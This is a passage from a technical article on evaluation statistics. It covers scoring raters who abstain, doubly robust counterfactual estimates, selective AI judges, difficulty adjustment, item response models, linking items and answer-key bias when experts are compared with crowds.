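Several methods can estimate the counterfactual score when both conditions hold. Suppose difficulty is the only feature of an item that matters, and the cautious rater's record looks like this.

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Right | 690 | 30 | 720 |
| Selective accuracy | 92% | 60% | 90% |

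One method is to predict the rater's accuracy on every item from the items they answered, which gives 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 60 = 85.6%. Another is to weight the answered items so that they also represent the skipped ones. The rater answered 750 of 800 easy items, so each counts as about 1.07 items, and 50 of 200 hard items, so each counts as 4. The weighted total of correct answers is 736 + 120 = 856 out of 1,000, also 85.6%.

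The *doubly robust estimator* combines the two. It computes the following for each item and averages the results:

μ(X) + [(1 − R) / (1 − π(X))] × (S − μ(X))

Here μ(X) is the predicted accuracy on items like this one, and π(X) is the predicted probability that the rater skips them. The first term is a prediction for every item, answered or not. The second term is zero for skipped items. For answered items, it is the prediction's error, scaled up to represent similar items that the rater skipped.

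The benefit appears when one of the two predictions is wrong. Suppose the analyst ignores difficulty and predicts 90% accuracy on every item, but predicts the skipping probabilities correctly. On the easy items, the rater got 690 right where the analyst predicted 675, and weighting turns this surplus of 15 into 16. On the hard items, the rater got 30 right where the analyst predicted 45, and weighting turns this shortfall of 15 into 60. The net correction is −44 items in 1,000, which lowers the accuracy estimate from 90% to 85.6%.

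Now suppose the analyst predicts accuracy correctly but assumes the rater skips every kind of item 20% of the time. The prediction errors cancel out within each difficulty level, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again 85.6%. If the analyst makes both mistakes, the estimate is 90%, the same as the selective accuracy.

Real items differ in more than difficulty, so analysts estimate μ and π with machine-learning models. Choe and colleagues use *cross-fitting*: they split the data into parts, fit the models on all parts but one, apply them to the part left out, and repeat this for each part. The predictions for an item therefore never come from a model fitted to that item. The resulting confidence interval is valid in large samples if the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of items. Each model's error can shrink more slowly than that.

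They tested the method on simulated data with two classifiers, each of which tended to abstain near its own decision boundary. The true counterfactual scores were 0.86 and 0.74, a difference of 12 points, but the selective scores were 0.86 and 0.81, a difference of only 5 points. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs, each with 2,000 items, in which a 95% confidence interval missed the true difference, which should be about 5% for a sound method.

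| Models used for μ and π | Prediction alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| Combination of several flexible models | 91% | 3% | 5% |

With the flexible combination, the doubly robust intervals were also half as wide as those from weighting. But in the top row, where linear models could fit neither the skipping pattern nor the accuracy pattern, the doubly robust interval missed the true value every time.

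Choe and colleagues also tested their method on 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, a standard image-classification dataset, where they could check the result against the hidden predictions. They measured performance with the Brier score, which takes account of the probabilities a classifier assigns as well as its top choice. One comparison used two versions of the same classifier, one abstaining below a confidence of 0.8 and the other below 0.5, so the true counterfactual difference was zero. The stricter version had 20 points less coverage and a selective score 0.06 higher. The doubly robust interval for the counterfactual difference ran from −0.005 to 0.018, which correctly included zero.

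That success was partly luck, because fixed thresholds violate overlap. According to the paper, the two versions skipped similar images and happened to have similar hidden scores on them. With partly random abstentions, as the theory requires, the interval was −0.014 to 0.008. In a third comparison, the classifiers did differ, by −0.029, and the interval of −0.051 to −0.028 only just contained that value.

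### Why people skip

The missing-at-random argument works for a classifier because its abstentions depend only on the item, which the analyst has, and perhaps a random draw. A human rater's skips also depend on many things that analysts don't record. A nurse may answer a question about a drug she gives every day and skip one about a drug she has never seen. If both questions are labeled "medical, hard" in the data, her skip gives information about her accuracy that the label doesn't.

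In the example, suppose the cautious rater would get 30 of the 50 skipped easy items right and 60 of the 150 skipped hard ones. The rater's true accuracy over all items would then be 81.0%, but the doubly robust estimate would still be 85.6%. More data would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting the error.

Khan and Carriquiry looked for signs of this in a test of palm-print examiners. The 185 examiners who decided at least one comparison of prints from different people were assigned 4,070 such comparisons and made no decision on 37% of them. Examiners employed outside the United States made half of the false matches in the study, although they were 18% of its active participants. They were also 29% of the examiners who left more than half their items blank, compared with 19% of all examiners in the analysis. A gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.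 Examiners from unaccredited laboratories, another error-prone group, also left more items blank. Two other traits linked to errors showed no such pattern.

This is fairly weak evidence, and an analyst could adjust for employer and accreditation anyway. It would be more worrying if examiners skipped harder prints more often. In seven cases an examiner rated a comparison's difficulty and then gave no verdict, and none of the seven was rated easy. Seven is very few, but outsiders can't check the rest because the study's researchers declined to release information about the comparisons that examiners never answered. Researchers who run such tests often say that examiners leave blanks because they are busy. Khan and Carriquiry reply that busy examiners may well do the easy comparisons first because those take less time.

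Pay affects skipping too. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) argues that workers should earn something for choosing "unsure", so that they stay honest, though the same budget then buys fewer labels. The skip rate then depends on the size of that payment as well as on what the workers know. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) is more positive about the option, arguing that it doesn't make raters lazy and that it picks out ambiguous items that are also hard for AI models. To the extent that this is right, a good measure of item difficulty would explain many of the skips, though not the nurse's.

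The argument can also fail for newer AI raters. A language model often writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and the reasoning varies from run to run. Poor reasoning in one run can produce both a wrong verdict and low confidence, so the same random variation affects both S and R. The proof by Choe and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it treats the prediction as fixed for a given item. Taking both the verdict and the confidence from many runs, as Jain and colleagues did with fifty, should remove most of the problem.

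### Other ways to score a skip

The counterfactual score covers only one question about a rater who skips items. The table shows several ways to score the cautious and bold raters. For the table, we assume that the bold rater also states a confidence for each answer and gets 736 of their 800 most confident answers right.

| Method | Cautious | Bold | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective accuracy | 90% | 85% | How far can we trust a judgment this rater gave? |
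| Skip counted as an error | 72% | 85% | How many correct judgments do we get per item sent? |
| Counterfactual score, adjusted for difficulty | 85.6% | 85% | How would the rater do if made to answer everything? |
| Matched coverage of 80% | 90% | 92% | Who does better if both may skip a fifth of the items? |
| Right +1, error −5, skip −1 | 120 | 100 | Who is worth more when errors are expensive? |
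| Right +1, error −2, skip −1 | 360 | 550 | Who is worth more when errors are cheap? |

Each rater wins three times. A report that gives only one of these figures has in effect chosen the winner by choosing the question.

The last two rows follow an approach that goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, which put a fixed cost on each abstention. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, let the cost of an error vary from question to question. If a correct answer is worth 1, an error costs L and an unnecessary refusal costs C, then a model that is right with probability p gains p − (1 − p)L on average by answering and loses C by refusing. It should answer when

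p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

With C = 2, the paper's main setting, a model should answer when it is at least 50% sure if the penalty for an error is 5, and at least 86% sure if the penalty is 20. In tests of 20 models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 61%. GPT-5 still scored slightly higher on utility because it refused more of the questions that had no proper answer. These rankings are only as reliable as the penalties, which Lei and colleagues derived mainly from AI judges' opinions about which mistakes would be worst.

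Counting a skip as an error avoids having to decide how bad a skip is compared with an error, and it suits a company that needs a verdict on every item. Jain and colleagues treated "can't confidently assess" this way. But this method rewards guessing. The cautious rater would raise their score from 72% to about 82% by tossing a coin on the 200 yes-or-no items they skipped. According to Khan and Carriquiry, one major forensic testing service counted "inconclusive" as an error until about 1998, but forensic studies now almost always count it as correct. Counting the cautious rater's skips as correct would give them a score of 92%.

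In 2017, Condessa and colleagues proposed a score that gives raters credit for skipping items they would have got wrong. It is useful for judging whether the skips were well chosen, but it can rank raters in the opposite order from the counterfactual score. Choe and colleagues describe two classifiers that abstain equally often on the same kinds of input. If they answered every item, the first would get 90% right and the second 80%. The second still scores higher on the 2017 measure, 0.72 to 0.66, because more of the answers it withheld would have been wrong.

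Matched coverage requires a confidence score for each answer, so that the analyst can keep, say, each rater's most confident 80%. The answers kept for the two raters may still be about different items. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) handles a related problem, unusable output, by keeping only the questions on which every method produced output that the researchers could score. An analyst could handle skips the same way, but the comparison would then apply only to items that every rater was willing to answer, which are probably the easier ones.

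A matched comparison can also give a different result at another level of coverage. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) includes a case where one confidence measure was ahead by 8.2 points at one operating point but behind when measured over the whole range, although neither gap was statistically clear. Researchers therefore often plot an *accuracy–coverage curve*, which shows selective accuracy as the rater answers fewer items, and summarise it by the area under the corresponding error curve.

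That summary is seriously flawed because it gives too much weight to mistakes in the most confident answers, as *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows. At each level of coverage, the error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of answers kept. A mistake in the most confident answer therefore adds 100 percentage points to the error rate at the first point on the curve, 50 at the second, and so on. With 20 answers, a mistake in first place adds almost five times as much to the area as one in tenth place. On an image dataset, this made one method look better than another that was both more accurate and better at ranking its own errors. Some of the mistakes responsible were on images with ambiguous or wrong labels, so a few bad labels can decide the result.

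Traub and colleagues instead divide the errors by all items, including the skipped ones. A mistake on the most confident answer then counts less than twice as much as one on the tenth most confident. The area under this new curve is the chance that, for two items picked at random, both answers are wrong, or one is wrong and has the higher confidence. Switching to this measure changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. It still treats all errors as equally serious, though. No curve helps when human raters answer or skip without stating a confidence, because each rater then supplies only a single point.

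### AI judges that escalate when unsure

Some AI judges now come with a mathematical guarantee about their selective accuracy. The best-known scheme is *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024). A cheap model picks the better of two answers to a prompt. If it isn't confident enough, a stronger model tries, and then a stronger one still. If none of them is confident enough, the pair gets no verdict. "Escalate" here means passing the pair to another AI model, not to a person.

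To measure confidence, the researchers prompt a model up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and check how far the simulated raters agree. They then set the thresholds on about 500 pairs that people have already judged. Starting from the strictest threshold, they loosen it step by step for as long as a cautious upper estimate of the disagreement with humans stays below the limit. The resulting guarantee is

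P(judge agrees with human | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the disagreement that the user will tolerate. It holds for at least 90% of the calibration sets one might draw.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena with a target of 85% agreement with humans, the scheme met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. Its agreement averaged 85.8%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-4 judging every pair, but it gave a verdict on only 63.2% of pairs. By the same arithmetic as for the cautious rater, its models' agreement with humans over all pairs could be anywhere from 54% to 91%, so these figures don't show that its models are better judges than GPT-4.

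The guarantee is also an average over the pairs that got a verdict. A judge could meet the 85% target overall while agreeing with people on only 60% of medical questions, if those were rare enough. The guarantee also depends on new pairs resembling the calibration pairs, although Jung and colleagues found that it still held when the new pairs came from different chatbots.

When several people gave opinions on each pair, an average of 81.5% sided with the majority on skipped pairs, compared with 90.2% on judged ones. Some skipped pairs probably have no clear right answer, so a hidden "error" on them may only be a difference in taste.

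Later papers have changed the guarantee, sometimes subtly. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) describes a judge that hands uncertain pairs to humans and counts each abstention as zero loss. A 10% limit on that loss is much weaker than a 10% limit on errors among verdicts, because a judge that rules on a fifth of the pairs and gets half of those wrong would still meet the limit on loss. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that evaluates uncertain items a second way before abstaining. This raises coverage, but the guarantee again applies only to accepted verdicts.

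*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the method of Jung and colleagues weakens when the judge picks the best of many answers, because higher confidence no longer reliably means more agreement with people. Their solution is to shortlist a few answers, then pick one only if the judge is confident. Simply trusting a model's own confidence works far worse than any of these schemes. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence reached 85% never achieved 85% agreement on two of the four datasets.

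Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, publish enough figures to work out what one such scheme hides. Their judge sees each pair in both orders and abstains when its averaged preference is close to even. It limits errors among accepted verdicts to 10%, on average over calibration sets, after the researchers remove ties. Because they also report the judge's accuracy on all pairs, we can solve for its error rate on the skipped ones:

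overall error = coverage × accepted error + (1 − coverage) × skipped error

| Test set and judge | Coverage | Error on accepted pairs | Error on all pairs | Error on skipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Qwen 7B | 24.6% | 9.7% | 26.2% | about 32% |
| MT-Bench, Llama 70B | 54.3% | 9.8% | 23.3% | about 39% |
| RewardBench, Qwen 7B | 59.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | about 33% |
| RewardBench, Llama 70B | 93.5% | 9.9% | 12.0% | about 42% |
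| Chatbot Arena, Qwen 7B | 43.0% | 9.9% | 23.4% | about 34% |
| Chatbot Arena, Llama 70B | 58.3% | 9.9% | 19.0% | about 32% |

In every row the accepted error is just under 10%, as promised, so this column can't show which judge is better. The judges differ in coverage and in their error rates on skipped pairs, which are three or four times as high as on accepted pairs. On two of the three test sets, the larger model skips fewer pairs but has a higher error rate on those it skips. Human raters who take over those pairs can then look worse, as the experts did when a better router chose their items.

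## Whether adjusting for difficulty removes the bias

If hard items make the experts look worse, the obvious remedy is to compare the groups on items of equal difficulty. In the 1,000-item example, comparing the groups separately on easy and hard items, then weighting the two results by the number of items of each kind, gives the true difference of 6.4 points.

But the example comes with correct difficulty labels. For real items, the argument for adjustment has four premises:

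1. Somebody can measure an item's difficulty before the raters judge it.
2. The measure captures everything that the router used and that also affects accuracy.
3. Both groups judged some items at every level of difficulty, which is the overlap condition again.
4. Difficulty means the same thing for both groups.

These premises matter because the mix of items can affect scores far more than the raters do. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) scored seven AI models on forecasting questions and attributed 85.2% of the variation in scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely, and crowds and experts probably differ more than these models did. Even so, a small difference in difficulty remaining after adjustment could affect scores more than a real difference in skill.

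### Four measures of difficulty

Analysts usually rely on one of four measures, and each has its own blind spot.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI confidence | How sure an AI rater is of its verdict | Items that the AI gets confidently wrong |
| Crowd disagreement | How often crowd raters give different answers | Items that most of the crowd gets wrong in the same way |
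| Predicted difficulty | A model's estimate, from the item's text, of how badly the crowd will do | Anything that the text doesn't reveal |
| Expert opinion | How hard the item looks to a specialist | Items that only non-specialists find hard |

In many routed schemes, crowd disagreement doesn't satisfy the first premise, because it can't be measured for items that the router sends straight to an expert.

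It also misses the items where the crowd does worst. Suppose each crowd rater has probability p of getting a yes-or-no item right. The chance that two raters disagree is

2p(1 − p),

which is 18% when p is 0.9 and also 18% when p is 0.1. On the first item, a majority vote of five raters is right 99% of the time. On the second, perhaps a question about a popular medical myth, it is right less than 1% of the time. An analyst who sorts items by disagreement would put both in the same "easy" group.

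Yang and colleagues found many such cases in their 2019 study of biomedical abstracts. In some sentences, every crowd rater had overlooked a phrase that the extraction model marked, so the raters agreed completely, yet the sentences got the maximum difficulty score. Some of these sentences were difficult, while in others the model was mistaken. The choice of measure also affected training results. Giving less weight in training to sentences with high predicted difficulty raised the F1 score for treatment phrases by 3.5 points, while weighting by predicted agreement raised it by only 0.3.

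A router or an analyst can compute predicted difficulty for every item in advance, but the predictions are noisy. The best predictions in the same study correlated with measured difficulty at 0.55 to 0.62, so they accounted for 30% to 39% of its variation.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which evaluates AI forecasting systems, measures difficulty and disagreement separately. It averages the systems' probabilities for each multiple-choice question and counts the question as difficult if the average is spread evenly over the options. It measures disagreement by how much the probabilities vary between systems. If every system assigns 50% to each option of a two-option question, the question is difficult but the systems don't disagree. Neither measure uses the outcome, so a question that every system gets confidently wrong still counts as easy.

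### How much bias a noisy measure leaves

Suppose the company's difficulty label is right for 80% of easy items and 80% of hard ones, and the label's mistakes are unrelated to the router's. The analyst compares the groups within each label.

| | Labelled easy | Labelled hard |
|---|---|---|
| Items the experts judged | 96 (32 truly hard) | 144 (128 truly hard) |
| Items the crowd judged | 584 (8 truly hard) | 176 (32 truly hard) |
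| Expert accuracy | 92.0% | 82.0% |
| Crowd accuracy | 94.5% | 88.6% |

The experts are still behind at both levels. Most of the experts' items labelled hard really are hard, while most of the crowd's are mislabelled easy items. Statisticians call the bias that remains after such an adjustment *residual confounding*. It is especially misleading here because a deficit at every level of difficulty looks like strong evidence that the experts are worse.

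To get one adjusted figure, the analyst weights the two levels by their shares of all 1,000 items (68% and 32%). The next table repeats the calculation for better labels.

| Accuracy of the difficulty label | Experts minus crowd after adjustment |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | −7.2 |
| 80% | −3.8 |
| 90% | −0.7 |
| 95% | +1.9 |
| 100% | +6.4 |

Adjusting for a difficulty label that is right 80% of the time removes about a quarter of the bias, and adjusting for one that is right 95% of the time removes about two-thirds. An analyst who sees the gap shrink from −7.2 to −3.8 with a crude measure therefore has some reason to suspect that a better one would shrink it further, but can't tell from the records how far.

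The router's own score captures whatever the router used, but if the router flags every item above a fixed score, the two groups will have no items with the same score. A different measure of difficulty will usually put some of each group's items at every level, but then the analyst has to ask why the router treated items at the same level differently. In the 1,000-item example, the router made random mistakes. In practice, it may have picked up something the measure left out, such as an unusual drug name.

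Good routing also makes the comparison less precise. In the example, the crowd judges only 40 truly hard items, so even with perfect labels the estimate of its accuracy on hard items has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. If the router sent all 200 hard items to experts, the crowd would judge none, and any figure for its accuracy on hard items would be a guess.

### What AI confidence measures

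AI confidence is the most convenient measure because an AI rater can cheaply rate every item before people do. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it works for routing, using 1,886 items from nine sources. The items covered specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, reading long documents and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Three to five Prolific participants also answered each item without help.

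The researchers left out one source on which the AI was already 98.3% accurate. They used 40% of the remaining items to calibrate the confidence scores and set routing thresholds, then tested the routers on the other 952 items. The AI was right on 68.9% of these and the human majority on 49.9%. The best router reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than the AI alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the difference could easily be noise.

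A perfect router would not have greatly improved the result either, because the AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of items, but the real routers captured only about a twentieth of that gain. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the AI's confidence, which was similar for right and wrong answers. On the three deception sources, a right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence.

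The paper's detailed results allow a closer look at the items on which the AI was least confident. The researchers took the bottom tenth by confidence from most sources and the bottom fifth from one, and 122 of these items were in the test set. The table compares accuracy on these 122 items with accuracy on all the test items, weighted to the same mix of sources.

| | AI, all items | AI, least confident | Human majority, all items | Human majority, AI least confident |
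|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five other sources (105 least-confident items) | 66% | 30% | 42% | 32% |
| Three deception sources (17 least-confident items) | 73% | 82% | 66% | 53% |

On the five other sources, low-confidence items were indeed harder for the AI, so the paper's description is a little too pessimistic there. But human accuracy also fell on these items, leaving humans only about as accurate as the AI, so sending them the items gained almost nothing.

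The AI's fall of 35 points, compared with about 10 for the humans, shows that AI confidence was a much better measure of difficulty for the AI than for people. An analyst who used it to adjust a comparison between two groups of people would therefore probably leave much of the bias in place. On the deception items, AI confidence was uninformative, so adjusting for it would remove none of the bias. Seventeen items are very few, but this finding comes from all the deception items in the test.

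AI confidence worked better on the Gemini sentences, where the AI was far more accurate above the confidence threshold than below it. An analyst therefore has to check the measure on each kind of task, using human judgments of items at every level of AI confidence. Xu and colleagues used only one fairly small AI model and no expert raters. Experts might have done much better on the specialist questions.

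### When difficulty differs between groups

An item's difficulty depends on who is rating it. One of the hard sentences in the biomedical study begins "Primary RP were screened". A crowd rater who doesn't recognise the abbreviation can't tell that it describes the patients, but the sentence is easy for a doctor who does.

People and AI differ in a similar way. In one set of conversations with hidden threats, Xu and colleagues found that people were better at noticing social manipulation and the AI was better at noticing technical attacks. In another set, people caught warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations.

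Difficulty also depends on the help raters get. When participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, their individual accuracy on the least-confident items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points on items the AI had answered correctly and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on items it had got wrong. So an item's difficulty for assisted raters depended partly on whether the AI was right, which nobody knows before judging.

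When experts and the crowd are compared within a difficulty level, both groups' averages are fair if chance alone decides which items at that level go to experts, even if the experts find all of those items easy. Bias arises when the routing depends on a kind of difficulty that the measure doesn't capture. The same problem affects statistical models that give each item one difficulty for all raters.

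### Estimating skill and difficulty together

These models estimate difficulty from the judgments themselves, without a separate measure. Most come from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to score exams whose questions differ in difficulty. *An IRT forecasting model* explains the appeal for forecasting, where people's average scores can depend on which events they choose. Estimating event difficulty and forecaster expertise together is meant to correct for this.

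A common version, which Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, set out, is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the rater's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates able raters from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the rater has a 50% chance of being right. Extended versions allow for lucky guesses and for careless slips by able raters. In the simpler versions, a wrong answer key can make an item look difficult, because able raters' correct answers are marked wrong.

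Other models work without an answer key. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) introduced one called GLAD in *Whose Vote Should Count More*. It covers items with two possible answers and assumes that

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)),

where α is the rater's skill and 1/β is the item's difficulty. A rater with skill 1 has a 73% chance of being right on an item with β = 1, and a rater with skill 2 has an 88% chance. On a much harder item, with β = 0.25, the chances are 56% and 62%. GLAD starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates skill and difficulty from it, uses those to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle.

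Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 online workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine or polite. GLAD's answers matched expert labels on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for a majority vote. GLAD also recovered raters' skills well in simulations, but every simulated rater labelled the same 2,000 images, so the routing problem didn't arise.

In GLAD's formula, a rater with positive skill always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the model doesn't fit the medical myth that nine in ten crowd raters get wrong. Without a known answer or enough expert votes, GLAD would normally treat the crowd's wrong answer as correct and the item as easy. The model allows negative skill, but that describes a rater who tends to be wrong about everything. Whitehill and colleagues suggest fixing the answers that are known for certain, which would help with those items.

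The shape of the formula matters even when nobody believes a myth. Converting each accuracy p in the 1,000-item example to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), shows how well each model fits. The experts' log odds exceed the crowd's by 0.95 on easy items and 0.98 on hard ones. An item response model with the same a for every item requires these two differences to be equal, so it fits almost perfectly. GLAD requires the ratio of the experts' log odds to the crowd's to be the same for all items, but it is 1.3 on easy items and 3.4 on hard ones. GLAD would therefore have to understate the experts' advantage on hard items, overstate it on easy ones, or both.

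*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) combines several of these ideas in one model, which estimates raters' accuracy and the true answers along with each item's difficulty, discrimination and guessing rate. It notes that the "crowd" in such models could also be experts, such as oncologists or lawyers. The models therefore seem well suited to comparing crowds with experts, provided both groups rate some of the same items.

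### Why the groups need items in common

Suppose many crowd raters judge items A and B, and many experts judge items C and D.

| Item | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | – |
| B | 80% | – |
| C | – | 85% |
| D | – | 75% |

A simple model, called *two-way fixed effects*, treats each score as the sum of a number for the rater's skill and a number for how easy the item is. The experts' average is 5 points below the crowd's, so

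−5 = experts' lead in skill − extra difficulty of C and D.

This is one equation with two unknowns. The groups could be equally skilled, with C and D 5 points harder than A and B, or the experts could be 20 points better, with C and D 25 points harder. Both explanations fit all four scores exactly, as do infinitely many others. More judgments of the same kind would make the scores more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

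Suppose the crowd also judges item C and gets it right 65% of the time. The experts scored 85% on it, so their lead is 20 points and C and D must be 25 points harder. Item C is a *linking item* because both groups judged it, which puts their scores on the same scale. But the calculation assumes that the experts' lead is the same on D as on C. If the crowd had judged D instead and scored 70%, the estimated lead would have been 5 points. An estimate based on one or two linking items can be badly wrong, particularly if somebody chose those items because they were unusual.

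Software doesn't necessarily warn the analyst when links are missing. GLAD's original implementation starts with the same assumption about every rater's skill. Without links, the data can't show which group is better, so the comparison between groups depends on that assumption. The method in *Evolving with Open Worlds* subtracts each question's average score from every system's score on that question. Applied to the four items above, this would compare the crowd only with itself and the experts only with themselves. Both groups would get an adjusted average of zero, which a reader could mistake for proof that they are equally good.

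A rater can also serve as the link. Suppose an AI judges all four items and is right 85% of the time on A, 75% on B, 70% on C and 60% on D. Its average accuracy is 15 points lower on C and D than on A and B, which implies that the experts are 10 points better than the crowd. If the crowd's accuracy would have been 25 points lower on C and D, this estimate is only half the experts' true lead. AI raters are the cheapest link available to a company, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the items that are hard for AI raters are often different from the ones that are hard for people.

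### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute faces this problem on ForecastBench, where it compares AI forecasts with those of *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that raw scores stopped being fair once forecasters began to answer different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the corrected formula:

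adjusted score = raw score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

If the average difficulty is 0.10, a raw score of 0.20 on a question of difficulty 0.25 adjusts to 0.05, and a raw score of 0.10 on a question of difficulty 0.05 adjusts to 0.15. The forecaster with the worse raw score has the better adjusted score.

ForecastBench uses two-way fixed effects to estimate the difficulty of questions it generates automatically from sources such as economic data series. For questions taken from prediction markets, it uses the market's Brier score as the difficulty.

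Little data links people to recent AI models. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, GPT-4.5, the best AI model in Bastani and colleagues' comparison, came out in February 2025, and they answered no questions in common. The researchers describe the reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5 as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It warned that extrapolating from 2024 becomes less reliable over time and announced a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had objected in April that the comparison was not head-to-head. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'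 services, but its objection is correct, and a new round would provide the missing direct comparison.

Simulations also provide evidence for the adjustment. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that the institute tested several scoring methods in simulations where it knew the forecasters' true ranking. The adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the raw score.

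Dominus then used 423,396 forecasts on market questions to check whether difficulty affects forecasters as much as it affects the market, and found that it affects them less. When the market's Brier score was one unit worse, the average forecaster's was only about two-thirds of a unit worse. Subtracting the market's full score therefore gives forecasters too much credit for answering hard questions. This made almost no difference for the superforecasters. Correcting for their mix of questions moved their adjusted score by 0.0006, while their lead over the market was 0.0173. They had answered more questions of middling uncertainty than usual and fewer that were nearly settled, and the effects almost cancelled. The effects wouldn't cancel like this if a router sent all the hard items to one group.

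### Combining expert and crowd labels at Meta

Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg (2026) designed Maven, a statistical model that Meta uses to estimate how well an AI system performs on yes-or-no tasks. Maven combines a small number of expert labels with a large number of crowd labels. They tested it on simulated and real data. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* reports that Maven's estimates are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and vary less than those from expert labels alone.

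Maven is designed to score the AI system, so crowd labels can be useful to it even if they are individually unreliable. Determining whether experts outperform the crowd is harder. Any method that corrects crowd labels with expert ones needs some basis for estimating how often the crowd is wrong. If experts review only flagged items, the estimate for unflagged items has to come from the method's assumptions.

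It helps to know how each item was selected. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen et al., 2022) describes Theodon, an earlier Meta system that samples items for human review with weights based on an AI classifier's scores. An analyst can use those weights to correct for the selection without guessing which items were difficult.

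## When experts also write the answer key

Most of the calculations so far assumed a perfect answer key. In practice, experts usually write the key, and researchers then use it to score other experts, or even the same ones. A flawed key can make experts look better or worse than they are, depending on who wrote it and which items it covers.

### Experts scored against their own labels

If a company uses its experts' labels as the answer key, the experts score 100% by definition and every disagreement counts as a crowd error. In the 1,000-item example, suppose both groups answer a yes-or-no question about every item, and their mistakes are unrelated within the easy items and within the hard ones. The groups then disagree on about 142 items, and the crowd is right on 39 of those. The experts lead by 6.4 points (94.4% to 88.0%) when both groups are scored against the true answers, but by 14.2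 points (100% to 85.8%) when both are scored against the experts' labels.

Having even one vote in the answer key can also raise a rater's score. Suppose three experts, each right 80% of the time, settle every yes-or-no answer by majority vote. Each expert agrees with the majority 84% of the time, but an equally accurate outsider agrees with it only 74% of the time. Medical researchers call this *incorporation bias*. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers can avoid it by leaving the test they are evaluating out of the reference standard.

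Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the same idea to decide whether an AI can replace human raters. They leave out one human at a time and score both that person and the AI by average agreement with the remaining humans. If we put the outsider in the AI's place, the outsider and the left-out expert both score 68%, as equally skilled raters should. The method needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items.

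### Key errors on hard items

Suppose a rater answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability a, the key is wrong with probability e, and the two kinds of error are independent. The rater matches the key when both are right, which has probability a(1 − e), or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. So

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

An expert who is right 90% of the time scores 88.4% if 2% of the answer key is wrong, but only 78% if 15% of it is wrong. Experts get more of the hard items than the crowd does, and the key is likely to be worse on those items, so its errors lower experts' scores more.

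The formula can also be written as a − e(2a − 1), so better raters lose more. If 15% of the key is wrong, a 90% rater loses 12 points, a 60% rater loses 3, and a coin-flipper loses nothing. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes a similar point about automatic scoring, that equal error rates don't guarantee equal bias in the two groups a study compares.

Suppose the key in the 1,000-item example is wrong on 2% of easy items and 15% of hard ones.

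| | Experts | Crowd | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge everything, perfect key | 94.4% | 88.0% | +6.4 |
| Both judge everything, flawed key | 91.1% | 86.0% | +5.1 |
| Routed items, perfect key | 86.0% | 93.2% | −7.2 |
| Routed items, flawed key | 79.4% | 91.3% | −11.9 |

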